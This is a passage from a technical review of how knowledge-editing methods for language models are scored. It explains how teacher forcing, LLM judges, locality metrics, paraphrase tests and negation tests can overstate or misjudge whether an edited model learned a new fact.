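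QAEdit asks who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Suppose that an edit has failed and the model would answer "Albert Einstein". If each word is one token, teacher forcing goes like this:

| Words given to the model after the question | Model's top next word | Correct word | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Albert | Wilhelm | 0 |
| Wilhelm | Conrad | Conrad | 1 |
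| Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen | 1 |

The failed edit scores 67%. The model gets both points by knowing how a famous name continues, which requires no knowledge of the Nobel Prize. Generating the answer on its own, it would have named Einstein and scored zero. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, asking who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The target is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", and a model that begins with "Beyoncé" still gets three of the five words right.

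However, teacher forcing can't give a wrong answer a perfect score under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its top token. If the top token is correct at every step given the correct tokens before it, the model will also get the first token right on its own, then the second, and so on to the end. Requiring every token to be right therefore gives the same result with or without teacher forcing, as long as the output stops at the target's length. Teacher forcing inflates scores only when the metric gives partial credit and the answer has more than one token. The second condition may partly explain why scores fell least on CounterFact, which has many short names of cities and languages.

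Exact match at the target's length is a useful figure from the study because it gives a model no credit for finishing a name that the evaluator had begun. With the instruction in place, it was 71.8% for FT-M, 78.3% for ROME, 70.4% for MEMIT, 46.0% for WISE and 0.3% for GRACE.

The practice seems to have spread by copying. Yang and colleagues found teacher forcing in the evaluation code released with ROME and with another early method. Later projects reused it, including EasyEdit, a widely used editing toolkit that now offers both kinds of scoring.

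Some newer papers also report scores both with and without teacher forcing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) tested editors after a long series of edits on a corrected version of MQuAKE, a dataset of multi-hop questions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 91.2% with teacher forcing and 60.4% without. The paper's own method, GLIME, scored 93.7% and 83.0%, so removing teacher forcing widened the gap between the methods from 2.5 to 22.6 points. On rewordings, though, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher without teacher forcing, 51.4% against 49.7%. The paper checks freely generated answers by matching strings, which can be more forgiving than checking each token in its place.

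### When the model does not stop

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem in the usual scoring. They use the term for leaks of both the answer's content and its length, and the length matters more. Without the instruction, FT-M scored 100% whether or not the model was fed the correct words. When the model had to end the answer itself, the judge's score for FT-M fell from 100% to 20.2%. ROME fell from 95.4% to 47.8%, MEMIT from 88.6% to 46.1%, GRACE from 99.2% to 30.1% and WISE from 70.0% to 4.6%.

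The models had usually given the target answer and then kept generating text. One, asked about the first Nobel Prize in physics, answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and repeated the name over and over. Another, asked for the first woman nominated to India's upper house, gave the target, "Mary Kom", and added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. A third wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when it should have said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st.

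All three have failed as products, since an assistant that repeats Röntgen's name until it reaches its output limit is not useful, but they may still have learned the fact. ROME's loss rewards the words of the target and contains nothing about what should follow them, and FT-M's loss likewise covers only the answer. Llama-3-8b is also a base model, trained to continue text, so it has no strong tendency to give a short answer and stop.

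The instruction "Please answer the question" raises FT-M's score under natural stopping from 20.2% to 52.8%, even though it makes the model *less* likely to begin with the target. This is some evidence that much of the failure is about stopping. The instruction doesn't contain the answer, so for at least 32% of the records, the model could give the right answer in an acceptable form but was scored as failing without the instruction.

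Still, some of the overrun may be a symptom of a bad edit. An edit that merely pushes the output towards "Röntgen", whatever comes before, would probably produce "Röntgen" repeatedly. An answer that contradicts itself about April 1st isn't good evidence of understanding either. But unedited base models also fall into loops under greedy decoding. The missing control is the unedited model, tested on facts it already gets right, with the same instruction and stopping rule. If it runs on just as often, the overrun isn't evidence of a bad edit.

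Until someone runs that control, the row of the ladder just above natural stopping is the better guide to whether the model picked up the answer at all. In that row, the three methods that change weights succeed on roughly 70% to 80% of the edit prompts, compared with 97% to 100% under the usual scoring and 53% to 56% under the full WILD scheme. This measure is still imperfect, because cutting the answer short hides any contradiction in the words that follow. It also covers only the original question with a short instruction in front, which is about the easiest test of whether a model has learned a fact.

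### How far to trust the judge

A language model used as a judge can accept "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but exact match can't. On short answers, the choice between them makes little difference. With the instruction, and with the output cut at the target's length, GPT-4o-mini passed 75.1% of FT-M's answers and exact match passed 71.8%. For ROME, the figures were 78.9% and 78.3%. But the largest drop in the study comes from long answers, where exact match can't be used to check the judge because it would fail almost any answer with extra words.

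The judge's instructions also affect the scores. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the template that Yang and colleagues used and prints it in full. One of the template's examples of an incorrect answer is a correct pair of names given three times. A judge that follows this example will fail a model for repeating itself, so these instructions cause at least part of the collapse under natural stopping.

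Gu and colleagues also argue that a mismatch in length biases the judge, since the targets are usually under five tokens long and the evaluation often lets the model write up to 512. They consider judges too sensitive to the wording of their instructions. They also estimate that judging their test set one answer at a time takes 651 minutes, against under two minutes for exact match on free answers. And since the judge's score depends only on what the model wrote, it doesn't show whether the old fact is still in the model, which their own multiple-choice test is meant to check.

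Their results show that a judge can be stricter or more lenient than exact match on the same questions. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 18.1% by exact match on free answers and 34.0% by the judge. After editing with RLEdit, a method based on reinforcement learning, it scored 72.5% by exact match but only 58.9% by the judge. The judge must have marked many answers wrong that matched the target exactly, probably because it also scored the text that followed.

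Pohl and colleagues compared LLM judges with human raters on 200 examples, most of them chosen because a matching answer turned up late in the text. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed with the raters on 90% to 96% of the answers, depending on the dataset. String matching, which looks for the target anywhere in the output, agreed on 88% to 92%. The smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed on only 63% to 76%, so a weak judge can be less accurate than string matching. The raters had to decide whether the *first* answer was correct and could ignore whatever came later. This criterion is closer to testing whether the model learned the fact, whereas the template used by Yang and colleagues is closer to testing whether the output is fit to use.

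String matching also makes errors, which limits how reliable free-generation tests are. In one CounterFact record, the new answer for where the statesman Alcide De Gasperi worked is "Rome". The edited model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament, described his career, and mentioned that he was born in Rome, and the output counted as a success because it contained the word. Pohl and colleagues found that such false passes become more common once the output is longer than about 30 tokens.

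*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measures how much an edit increases the model's uncertainty across systematically varied prompts, rather than marking single answers. It reports an increase for every kind of weight update tested and concludes that current scoring overestimates the reliability of single edits. Higher uncertainty is a reason to doubt an edit, but it doesn't show which answer the model would give.

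### What an unedited model scores

An efficacy of 90% should be compared with what the model scores without any edit. Gu and colleagues measured this baseline on 1,000 zsRE facts, alongside AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, an editor designed for long series of edits. All figures are efficacy in percent.

| Model and method | Teacher forcing | Exact match on free answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
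| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| with AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| with RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| with UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unedited | 41.9 | 13.2 | 22.9 |
| with UltraEdit | 74.2 | 23.3 | 31.3 |

An unedited model gets nearly half of the available teacher-forced credit. Some of this may be real knowledge, since zsRE's targets are true. But there should be very little of it, because Gu and colleagues kept only facts for which the model's own answer differed from the target. Yet the judge accepted a third of the unedited model's answers. Either the selection kept facts for which the model's answer differed from the target only in wording, or the judge is lenient.

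Teacher forcing overstates the gain from editing even when the unedited model's score is subtracted. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UltraEdit gains 32 points over the unedited model with teacher forcing, but only 10 when the model has to write the answer itself. Most of the teacher-forced gain comes from tokens that don't form a correct answer.

Comparing editors with an unedited model can also reveal weak tests. Pohl and colleagues scored an unedited GPT-J the same way as the editors they tested, pooling all the test questions for each record. On MQuAKE, MEMIT scored 21.1% with token matching and the unedited model 20.4%. On RippleEdits, a dataset about the consequences of edits, the unedited model scored 54.3% by string matching, higher than any of the four editors. This is partly because the dataset includes questions about whether the model has kept its old knowledge, which an unedited model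 passes by design. Averaging those questions with the rest gives a model credit for not being edited, so the average is a poor way to choose an editor.

Using false facts as edit targets can keep the baseline low. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an efficacy of 38.1% on zsRE and 7.6% on CounterFact, whose targets are false. False targets don't lower the baseline for locality, because the right answers there are true in both datasets.

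### Scoring what the edit should not change

The single edits in the study by Yang and colleagues mostly left other answers intact, but FT-M on Llama-3-8b was an exception. It had the highest WILD efficacy of any combination on CounterFact, 91.6%, and a locality of 13.8%. Anyone choosing a method by efficacy alone would have picked the one that did the most damage. Detecting that damage depends on the locality score, which Liu and colleagues argue in their 2026 study doesn't work.

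They examine two accuracy measures used on zsRE. S-accuracy (sample accuracy) requires the model to generate the dataset's answer exactly. T-accuracy is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts under teacher forcing. They also had an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 locality questions freely, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, judged that only 33% of the responses agreed with the dataset.

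On the questions the model had answered correctly, its S-accuracy was 0.5% and its T-accuracy 40.6%. On those it had got wrong, the figures were 0.0% and 37.6%. S-accuracy is too low because it fails correct answers that are worded differently, and an open-ended chat model rarely replies with exactly the expected string. T-accuracy is too high because it gives credit for predictable endings, such as "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was. The more serious problem is that T-accuracy was only three points higher for facts the model knew than for facts it didn't, so it is weak evidence of whether an edit has removed a fact.

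CounterFact's probability rule does somewhat better but is lenient. The unedited model passed it on 97.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 81.2% of those it hadn't.

Liu and colleagues propose to do without a correct answer and compare the edited model with its former self. For an unrelated question $q$, they take the probabilities of the next token at the end of the question, before the edit ($P$) and after it ($P'$). One measure is the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,P'(\cdot\mid q))$, which is zero if nothing has changed. The other is easier to read. Let $S_k$ be the model's $k$ most probable next tokens before the edit and $S'_k$ those after it. Then

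$$\text{top-}k\text{ overlap}=\frac{|S_k\cap S'_k|}{k}.$$

If four of the ten most probable tokens have dropped out, the top-10 overlap is 60%. With $k=1$, the average overlap across many questions is the share of questions for which the model's first token stays the same.

To test these measures, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT and varied the weight its objective gives to preserving other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. T-accuracy on zsRE stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%. This was always above the unedited model's 38.5%, which would suggest that editing had improved unrelated knowledge. The top-1 overlap fell steadily from 82.6% to 29.4% as the weight decreased. At MEMIT's usual setting it was 43.6%, so the edited model began its answer differently on more than half of the unrelated questions.

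The new measure also changes which methods look safe. Of ten methods tested on zsRE, AdaEdit had the highest T-accuracy, 48.0%, but a top-1 overlap of only 13.8%. RLEdit had a T-accuracy of 36.7%, two points below the unedited model, and a top-1 overlap of 1.7%. Liu and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranks the ten methods similarly on zsRE and CounterFact, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.10 for the old locality scores and 0.82 for the new ones.

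The case against the old scores is stronger than the case for the new ones. The test with MEMIT is partly circular, because the preservation weight limits how far the model's internal outputs drift, and the new measures track drift in its predictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weight doesn't fully determine locality, and that the next token alone leaves out much of what a model would generate. If a model used to begin "The answer is Hugo Weaving" and now begins "Hugo Weaving", it has kept the fact, but its top-1 overlap still falls. Since the edits train the model to give bare answers, much of the measured damage could be a change of style. The overlap can also be high when a method barely edits the model. WISE reached 97.7% on CounterFact with an efficacy of 18.0%. A low overlap shows that the model has changed, but checking whether it has lost any facts still requires reading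 its answers.

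## Experiments that change the question: paraphrase, negation and true-or-false

Scoring the edit prompt more strictly shows whether a model really gives the new answer, but not why. To find out why, researchers change the question. A model that memorised a sentence should fail when the question is reworded. A model that ties a name to an answer should pass that test but fail when a question contains the same name and has a different answer.

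### Edits that depend on the wording

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to separate "superficial wording changes" from deeper ones, and rewordings of the edit prompt are the main tool for doing so. Under the usual scoring, the methods that Yang and colleagues tested averaged only 40.5% on CounterFact's rewordings, against 96.5% on its edit prompts, which looks like proof that editing mostly memorises sentences. But the same methods averaged 79.2% on zsRE's rewordings and 77.9% on QAEdit's, so a lot depends on who wrote the rewordings and how. These are the generalisation scores for Llama-3-8b, in percent:

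| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 99.5 | 58.8 | 98.8 |
| ROME (repaired) | 97.1 | 42.2 | 86.5 |
| MEMIT | 96.1 | 51.6 | 88.6 |
| WISE | 82.5 | 50.8 | 87.6 |
| GRACE | 26.1 | 0.8 | 36.6 |

CounterFact's rewordings are strange. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) prints the full record for Danielle Darrieux, which has two rewordings. One is "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native". The other opens with a sentence about an unreleased album and ends "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". In both, a model has to ignore the irrelevant opening. The first can also properly continue with "speaker of English", which token-by-token scoring would mark as wrong.

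When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8b write whole answers and had a judge mark them, efficacy fell, but generalisation on CounterFact rose for the three methods that change the model's weights. ROME rose from 42.2% to 49.1%, MEMIT from 51.6% to 55.7% and FT-M from 58.8% to 61.3%. This is some evidence that the usual scoring makes these methods look slightly worse on CounterFact's rewordings than they are, although they still fail on 39% to 51% of them.

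GRACE is the clearest case of memorised wording. It got a perfect score on the edit prompts but only 0.8% on CounterFact's rewordings. Its higher scores on the other two datasets probably don't come from the edits, because partial credit gives even an unedited model a good part of the marks when the targets are true.

GRACE's matching rule explains the failure. According to *Aging with GRACE*, the stored value takes over only if a new prompt's internal state $h$ lies within the radius $\epsilon_j$ of the nearest key $k_j$:

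$$\|h - k_j\| < \epsilon_j .$$

In a GPT-style model, the comparison uses the state at the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the next word. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" ends in "is", and the rewordings end in "native" and "language". Different words can follow each of these endings, so it isn't surprising that the states lie far apart even though the prompts are about the same fact.

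*WISE* (2024), the paper that introduced the other external-memory method, reports trying larger radii for GRACE on Llama-2-7B, but generalisation stayed low at every starting radius tested (1, 3, 10 and 500). This is partly because GRACE shrinks the radii of neighbouring entries with different answers, so even a huge starting radius becomes small after a series of edits. This shrinking can't explain the 0.8%, because Yang and colleagues made each edit in a fresh copy of the model, where the only key had no neighbours. Their radius must have been too small to reach the rewordings. A larger one would reach them, but it would leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged only if rewordings reliably lay closer to the key than those questions did. *WISE* concludes that the last token's state represents meaning too poorly for this.

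*Aging with GRACE* reports that edits carried over to unseen rewordings. That experiment used T5, an older kind of model whose encoder reads the whole question before the answer begins, and the edits included other rewordings of the same questions.

### What happens when methods train on paraphrases

A very low paraphrase score is good evidence that the model has memorised the wording, but a high score is harder to interpret because an editing method can raise it by training for it.

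Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, show how easy it is to raise a paraphrase score without training on real paraphrases. They fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits at once, with the loss applied only to the answers. Generalisation, the score on paraphrased prompts, was 62.1% under the probability rule. Adding 15 "pseudo-paraphrases" of each fact to the training data raised it to 92.5%, above MEMIT's 88.6%. A pseudo-paraphrase is some random words from the model followed by the original sentence, so it doesn't rephrase the fact. One example is "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English".

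CounterFact's test prompts also open with irrelevant text, so this training prepares the model for a feature of the test that has nothing to do with the fact. The model must also have transferred some of what it learned, because the test prompts then continue in words that the training data doesn't contain. Gangadhar and Stratos don't separate the two effects, but one could do so by removing the opening sentences from CounterFact's rewordings and testing again. The same doubt applies to a lesser degree to ROME, whose loss is also computed with random text before the edit prompt.

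The edited models look worse when judged on the free text they write. The table shows CounterFact's two measures of this text. Fluency falls when the text becomes repetitive, and consistency is the text's similarity to reference texts about things that really have the new property.

| GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits | Generalisation | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.7 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
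| MEMIT | 88.6 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 62.1 | 563.6 | 6.1 |
| with pseudo-paraphrases | 92.5 | 550.7 | 4.7 |
| with random unedited facts as well | 93.6 | 352.0 | 5.2 |

The last method succeeds on more rewordings than MEMIT, but its text about the subjects resembles the reference texts far less than the unedited model's does. Most of this drop probably reflects general damage to the model. *Better Call SAUL* (2024) also finds that pseudo-paraphrases degrade the text, and suggests that their unnatural sentences are the cause. In Gangadhar and Stratos's results, though, the random facts account for most of the fall in fluency, and the pseudo-paraphrases for only a small part.

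They partly fixed this by also training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which brought fluency back up to 609.2 and consistency to 29.2. But 29.2 is the consistency level of an unedited model, and MEMIT's edits raised it to 40.1. The fine-tuned model answers most rewordings correctly, but judging by consistency, which is a crude measure, the new facts don't appear in what it writes.

Optimising on real paraphrases doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, had GPT-4o write paraphrases of each edit and gave MEMIT five of them to optimise. The paraphrase score improved, but the score on every other task in their benchmark got worse. They suspect that the model learned to produce the target however someone phrases the question, which is a stronger version of the tendency they wanted to remove.

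No set of rewordings can detect that habit, because the target is the right answer to all of them.

### Questions for which the target is wrong

Zhang and colleagues call the habit editing overfit. An edited model has it when it gives the edit target to related questions for which the target is the wrong answer. They built a benchmark, EVOKE, to measure it, with 1,489 false edits drawn largely from existing datasets. One edit changes where the British musician Spike Hughes came from, from London to Philadelphia. EVOKE's six tasks for it are:

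| Task | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia |
| Paraphrase | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia |
| Multi-hop reasoning | A question about the famous food of his home city | Cheesesteaks |
| Prefix distraction | The new fact, then "Max Mosley originates from" | London |
| Subject specificity | The profession of Spike Hughes is | Musician |
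| Relation specificity | Max Mosley originates from | London |

"Philadelphia" is the wrong answer in the last four tasks. Relation specificity is another name for CounterFact's ordinary locality test. Subject specificity, the test that CounterFact lacks, checks a different fact about the edited subject.

One metric is the average probability of the edit target, $P'(o^*\mid q)$, where $q$ is the question. Zhang and colleagues record the probability of the right answer $a$ in the same way, and that of the answer $a^c$ that was right before the edit. Two further scores compare these probabilities:

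$$\text{EOS} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\big[P'(a\mid q) > P'(o^*\mid q)\big], \qquad \text{AMS} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\big[P'(a\mid q) > P'(a^c\mid q)\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues treat the Editing Overfit Score (EOS) as a primary indicator of overfitting. Despite the name, a high EOS means little overfitting. The Answer Modify Score (AMS) is high when the old answer no longer interferes.

The results for GPT-J are below. The first number in each cell is the average probability of the edit target and the second is the EOS, both in percent.

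| Model | Multi-hop | Prefix distraction | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.27 / 94.2 | 4.6 / 64.8 | 0.6 / 80.4 | 0.3 / 84.3 |
| ROME | 41.03 / 34.9 | 26.1 / 32.6 | 54.2 / 6.8 | 2.5 / 79.6 |
| MEMIT | 25.80 / 50.5 | 18.3 / 39.3 | 33.5 / 17.7 | 1.0 / 82.1 |
| MEND | 3.94 / 84.4 | 36.3 / 29.4 | 12.1 / 33.8 | 13.3 / 53.1 |

The paper's headline result comes from multi-hop questions that can't sensibly have the edit's target as an answer. After a ROME edit, GPT-J's probability of answering such a question with the target rises from 0.27% to 41.03%. For example, when asked for the city's famous food, the model is likely to reply with the name of the city.

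The subject-specificity scores are worse, and easier to interpret because these questions need no reasoning. After a ROME edit, the target's average probability on questions like "The profession of Spike Hughes is" is 54%. The right answer is more probable than the target on 7% of them. A link from the name to the new answer would produce exactly this pattern, and it's hard to see how learning where Spike Hughes came from would. The relation-specificity score, which most papers report as locality, barely changes. ROME looks precise in those papers because the usual test only includes questions about other people.

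With MEND, by contrast, the target answer leaks both to other subjects with the same relation and to other questions about the same subject, probably because the method ties the answer to the whole prompt rather than to the subject's name. MEND's low multi-hop figure is weak evidence in its favor, since it passed only 54% of the paraphrase prompts.

The link does not seem to explain all of these results, however. On the multi-hop questions, ROME also raised the probability of the right answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, and the share of questions on which the right answer was more probable than the old one rose from 31% to 81%. A link that only produced "Philadelphia" wouldn't make "cheesesteaks" more likely. The edited model can apparently use the new fact to some extent, but the target displaces the answer that follows from it. How far the target leaks also depends on the combination of method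 and model. On Llama-2-7B, ROME's average target probability was only 21.7% on multi-hop questions and 21.8% on subject specificity, while MEMIT's was 30.5% and 39.1%, higher than on GPT-J.

### A repair called Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues first tried standard remedies for overfitting. A tighter limit on how far the weights could move reduced overfitting, but mainly by making the edits fail. Larger batches of edits made little difference. Adding other facts about the same subject to the optimisation helped on all four tasks where the edit's target is the wrong answer. However, these facts had the same form as the subject-specificity questions, so for that task the model was trained on the format of the test.

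Their own remedy, Learn the Inference, starts from the observation that a model can usually use a new fact if the prompt states it. The researchers put a sentence such as "Imagine that Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia" before the edit prompt, run the *unedited* model, and record how it processes the text. Then they look for an edit that makes the model behave the same way without the sentence. With ROME, the search for the new value minimises

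$$\mathcal L = \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{state}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{target}} .$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{state}}$ measures how much the edited model's state in a later layer, at the end of the name, differs from the recorded state. $\mathcal L_{\text{output}}$ makes the same comparison for the probabilities of the next word. $\mathcal L_{\text{target}}$ is ROME's usual reward for giving the target. Without $\mathcal L_{\text{output}}$, the results were about as bad as ROME's.

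With all three terms, the average probability that GPT-J assigned to the target after a ROME edit fell from 41.03% to 11.12% on multi-hop questions and from 54.2% to 10.2% on subject specificity. The paraphrase score fell only from 99.3% to 96.3%. This is a large improvement, but on subject specificity the edited model still gave the right answer a higher probability than the target on only 28% of questions, compared with 80% before any edit.

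The right answers to the multi-hop questions did not become more probable either. Their average probability was 18.0% with ROME and 17.2% with the repair. These figures suggest that the model became less likely to give the target and that the probability went to other wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that overfitting suppresses correct answers and reducing it allows the model to give them. Imitating a model that has merely read "Imagine that..." may push the edited model less strongly towards the target than ROME's usual loss, which stops only when the target is almost certain. A weaker push would do less harm on questions where the target is wrong, even if the model had learned no more of the fact.

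### Adding the word "not"

If the repair taught models to use the fact, it should also help on tests that its designers didn't have in mind. Liu and colleagues (2025) provide one such test by adding "not" to the edit prompt.

They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEMIT with Learn the Inference, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The facts came from CounterFact, zsRE, MQuAKE and Wiki-Counterfact, with 2,000 edits from each. They negated the edits as well as the test prompts, which gives four pairings:

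| Label | Sentence used for the edit | Test prompt | Is "English" acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is | Yes |
| PN | Her mother tongue is English | Her mother tongue is not | No |
| NN | Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is not | Yes |
| NP | Her mother tongue is not English | Her mother tongue is | No |

The score for each pairing is the share of prompts after which the model gives exactly the edit target. PP is ordinary efficacy. "Rectified efficacy" subtracts a score that should be low from one that should be high. There are four ways to do this, and their average comes to

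$$\frac{\text{PP} + \text{NN} - \text{PN} - \text{NP}}{2}.$$

A model that ignores "not" scores zero. A score of 100 is a slightly unfair ideal, because a model that has learned that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English could correctly complete the NN prompt with "German".

MEMIT's results on Llama-3 are typical of the nine methods:

| Dataset | PP | PN | NN | NP | Rectified efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
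| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 22.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 9.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 26.7 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 |

On CounterFact, the edited model gives the target for 98.2% of the plain prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. The other methods range from 67% to 77% on the negated prompts. When the edit itself is a negated sentence, such as the true statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, the model will usually say that it is English. Qwen2.5 does no better on CounterFact, with a rectified efficacy of 15.9 for MEMIT. Llama-3's worst figures are on zsRE, perhaps partly because that benchmark's prompts are questions, and a negated question is odd to answer.

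Learn the Inference barely helps. MEMIT with Learn the Inference answers 66.9% of negated CounterFact prompts with the target, 2.5 points less than MEMIT alone. On zsRE and MQuAKE the gains are three or four points. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues tested the method mostly on single edits, while Liu and colleagues made 2,000. Still, if the method had taught the model to reason with the fact as though it had read it in the prompt, it should have done better on a change as simple as negation.

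### How much the negation results prove

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets, and that editing probably works through shortcuts. Their results for Wiki-Counterfact don't fit the first claim. On Llama-3, the nine methods gave the target answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts after a positive edit. They write that unwanted answers are usually more common on this dataset than on the others, but their table shows the opposite for these prompts. MEMIT's rate of giving the target answer fell from 77.5% to 6.2% when one word in the prompt changed. A bare link between name and answer can't produce that drop, since the name is in both prompts.

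This doesn't show that the model understood the negated sentence. Under the more lenient probability rule, MEMIT's new answer was still more probable than the old one on 80.3% of those same negated prompts. If the edit were true, the old answer would be a correct completion after "not" and the new one would be false, so the old answer should have been more probable. The edited model probably favored some third continuation, since English allows many after "is not", with the target close behind. When the edit itself was negated, the model still gave the target on 43.6% of the plain prompts. The Wiki-Counterfact results refute the idea that edited models always ignore "not", but they are poor evidence that the models apply it correctly to the new fact.

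The study's larger gap is that Liu and colleagues report no negation scores for unedited models, which would serve as a control. Language models can have trouble with negation without any editing. Kassner and Schütze, in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), inserted negations by hand into standard fill-in-the-blank questions and found that models such as BERT hardly distinguished the negated versions from the originals. Those models are much older and smaller than Llama-3, so the size of the problem may have changed a good deal. The 69.4% figure supports the criticism of editing only if an unedited Llama-3 makes the same mistake much less often, for example if it completes "The mother tongue of Jean-Paul Sartre is not" with "French" 5% of the time rather than half the time.

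Running the unedited model on the same prompts would not be an adequate control. Before the edit, Darrieux's mother tongue is French, so "English" is a correct and rather natural completion of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". An edited model could therefore answer "English" either because it took up the edit and ignored the "not", or because it understood the "not" and kept its old knowledge of Darrieux. The second reason seems unlikely to account for most of the 69.4%, because a model with its old knowledge has many other languages to choose from, but the scores don't distinguish between the two. A proper control would negate facts that the unedited model already knows in the same way, and count how often it asserts the known answer anyway. An edited model should then assert the edited answer under negation no more often than that.

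Even without an unedited model as a control, the negation scores can still be compared between datasets and methods. EVOKE's subject-specificity result is better evidence for a link between name and answer, because it includes an unedited model and contains no negation. The negation scores on three of the four datasets are consistent with such a link, but a general weakness with "not" might produce much the same scores.

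### True or false

In their other experiment, Liu and colleagues keep the fact but change the form of the answer. They join the edit prompt and the target into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and tell the edited model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply only "True" or "False", where "True" is correct. An edit that only makes the model more likely to write "English" doesn't help it answer correctly, since the statement already contains the word.

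For MEMIT, the share of edits passed was as follows, in percent:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5, efficacy | Qwen2.5, true-or-false | Llama-3, efficacy | Llama-3, true-or-false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4 | 37.3 | 98.2 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 96.5 | 48.8 | 95.4 | 64.4 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 13.6 | 77.5 | 60.9 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 14.9 | 96.7 | 32.8 |

MEMIT makes Qwen2.5 output that Darrieux's mother tongue is English far more reliably than it makes the model affirm the statement when asked. Liu and colleagues consider the two tasks about equally hard, so they take the gap as further evidence of shortcuts.

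The way the second score is calculated lowers it. The calculation reasonably excludes statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, because those show no change, but it counts statements that went from "True" to "False" as failures. Suppose the model called 40 of 100 statements true before editing. After editing, 30 of those are still "True" and 10 have become "False", while 30 of the other 60 have become "True". The edited model now accepts 60 of the 100 statements, but its score is 30 out of 70, or 43%. Counting only the statements it had rejected at first would give 50%. How often statements went from "True" to "False" in the experiment is unknown, so the effect on the score could be trivial or substantial.

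The Llama-3 column can also be read more favourably. Since the rule removes every statement that stayed "True", every pass is a statement that the model rejected before the edit and accepted afterwards. On CounterFact, nearly two thirds of the counted statements pass. MEMIT's loss doesn't include the word "True", and simply making "English" more likely would not produce it. So the model can use the new fact, or at least an association between Darrieux and English, in a task other than completing the sentence.

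However, an association might be enough to pass. If the model now links "Darrieux" with "English", it may accept the statement without representing English as her *mother tongue*. Thousands of edits could also have made the model more likely to answer "True" to any statement. One result suggests this. On Qwen2.5 with MQuAKE facts, a method called EMMET had an efficacy of 38.2%, lower than most of its rivals, but a true-or-false score of 74.1%, while none of the others reached 20%. A damaged model that favours "True" is a more likely explanation than EMMET having taught the model nearly twice as many facts as it could state.

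Learn the Inference does worse than plain MEMIT on this test. On Llama-3 it scores lower on all four datasets, with 54.4% against MEMIT's 64.6% on CounterFact and 45.8% against 60.9% on Wiki-Counterfact, although the two methods have almost the same efficacy on CounterFact. This would be expected if the repair mainly weakens the edit, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that it teaches the model to reason from the new fact.

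The edited model should accept every statement in the test, so the score can't distinguish a model that has learned the new fact from one that accepts any statement. Adding "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is Italian" would help detect indiscriminate acceptance. Adding "Danielle Darrieux was born in English" or the more plausible "Danielle Darrieux taught English" would test whether the model merely associates her with English. Adding the original statement, that her mother tongue is French, would test whether the old fact is still there.

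## Experiments that look for the old fact after an edit

Gu and colleagues looked for the old fact by listing the old answer beside the new one and asking the edited model to choose. The model should choose the new answer if the edit replaced the old fact, but it may still choose the old one if the edit only made the new answer easier to produce.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

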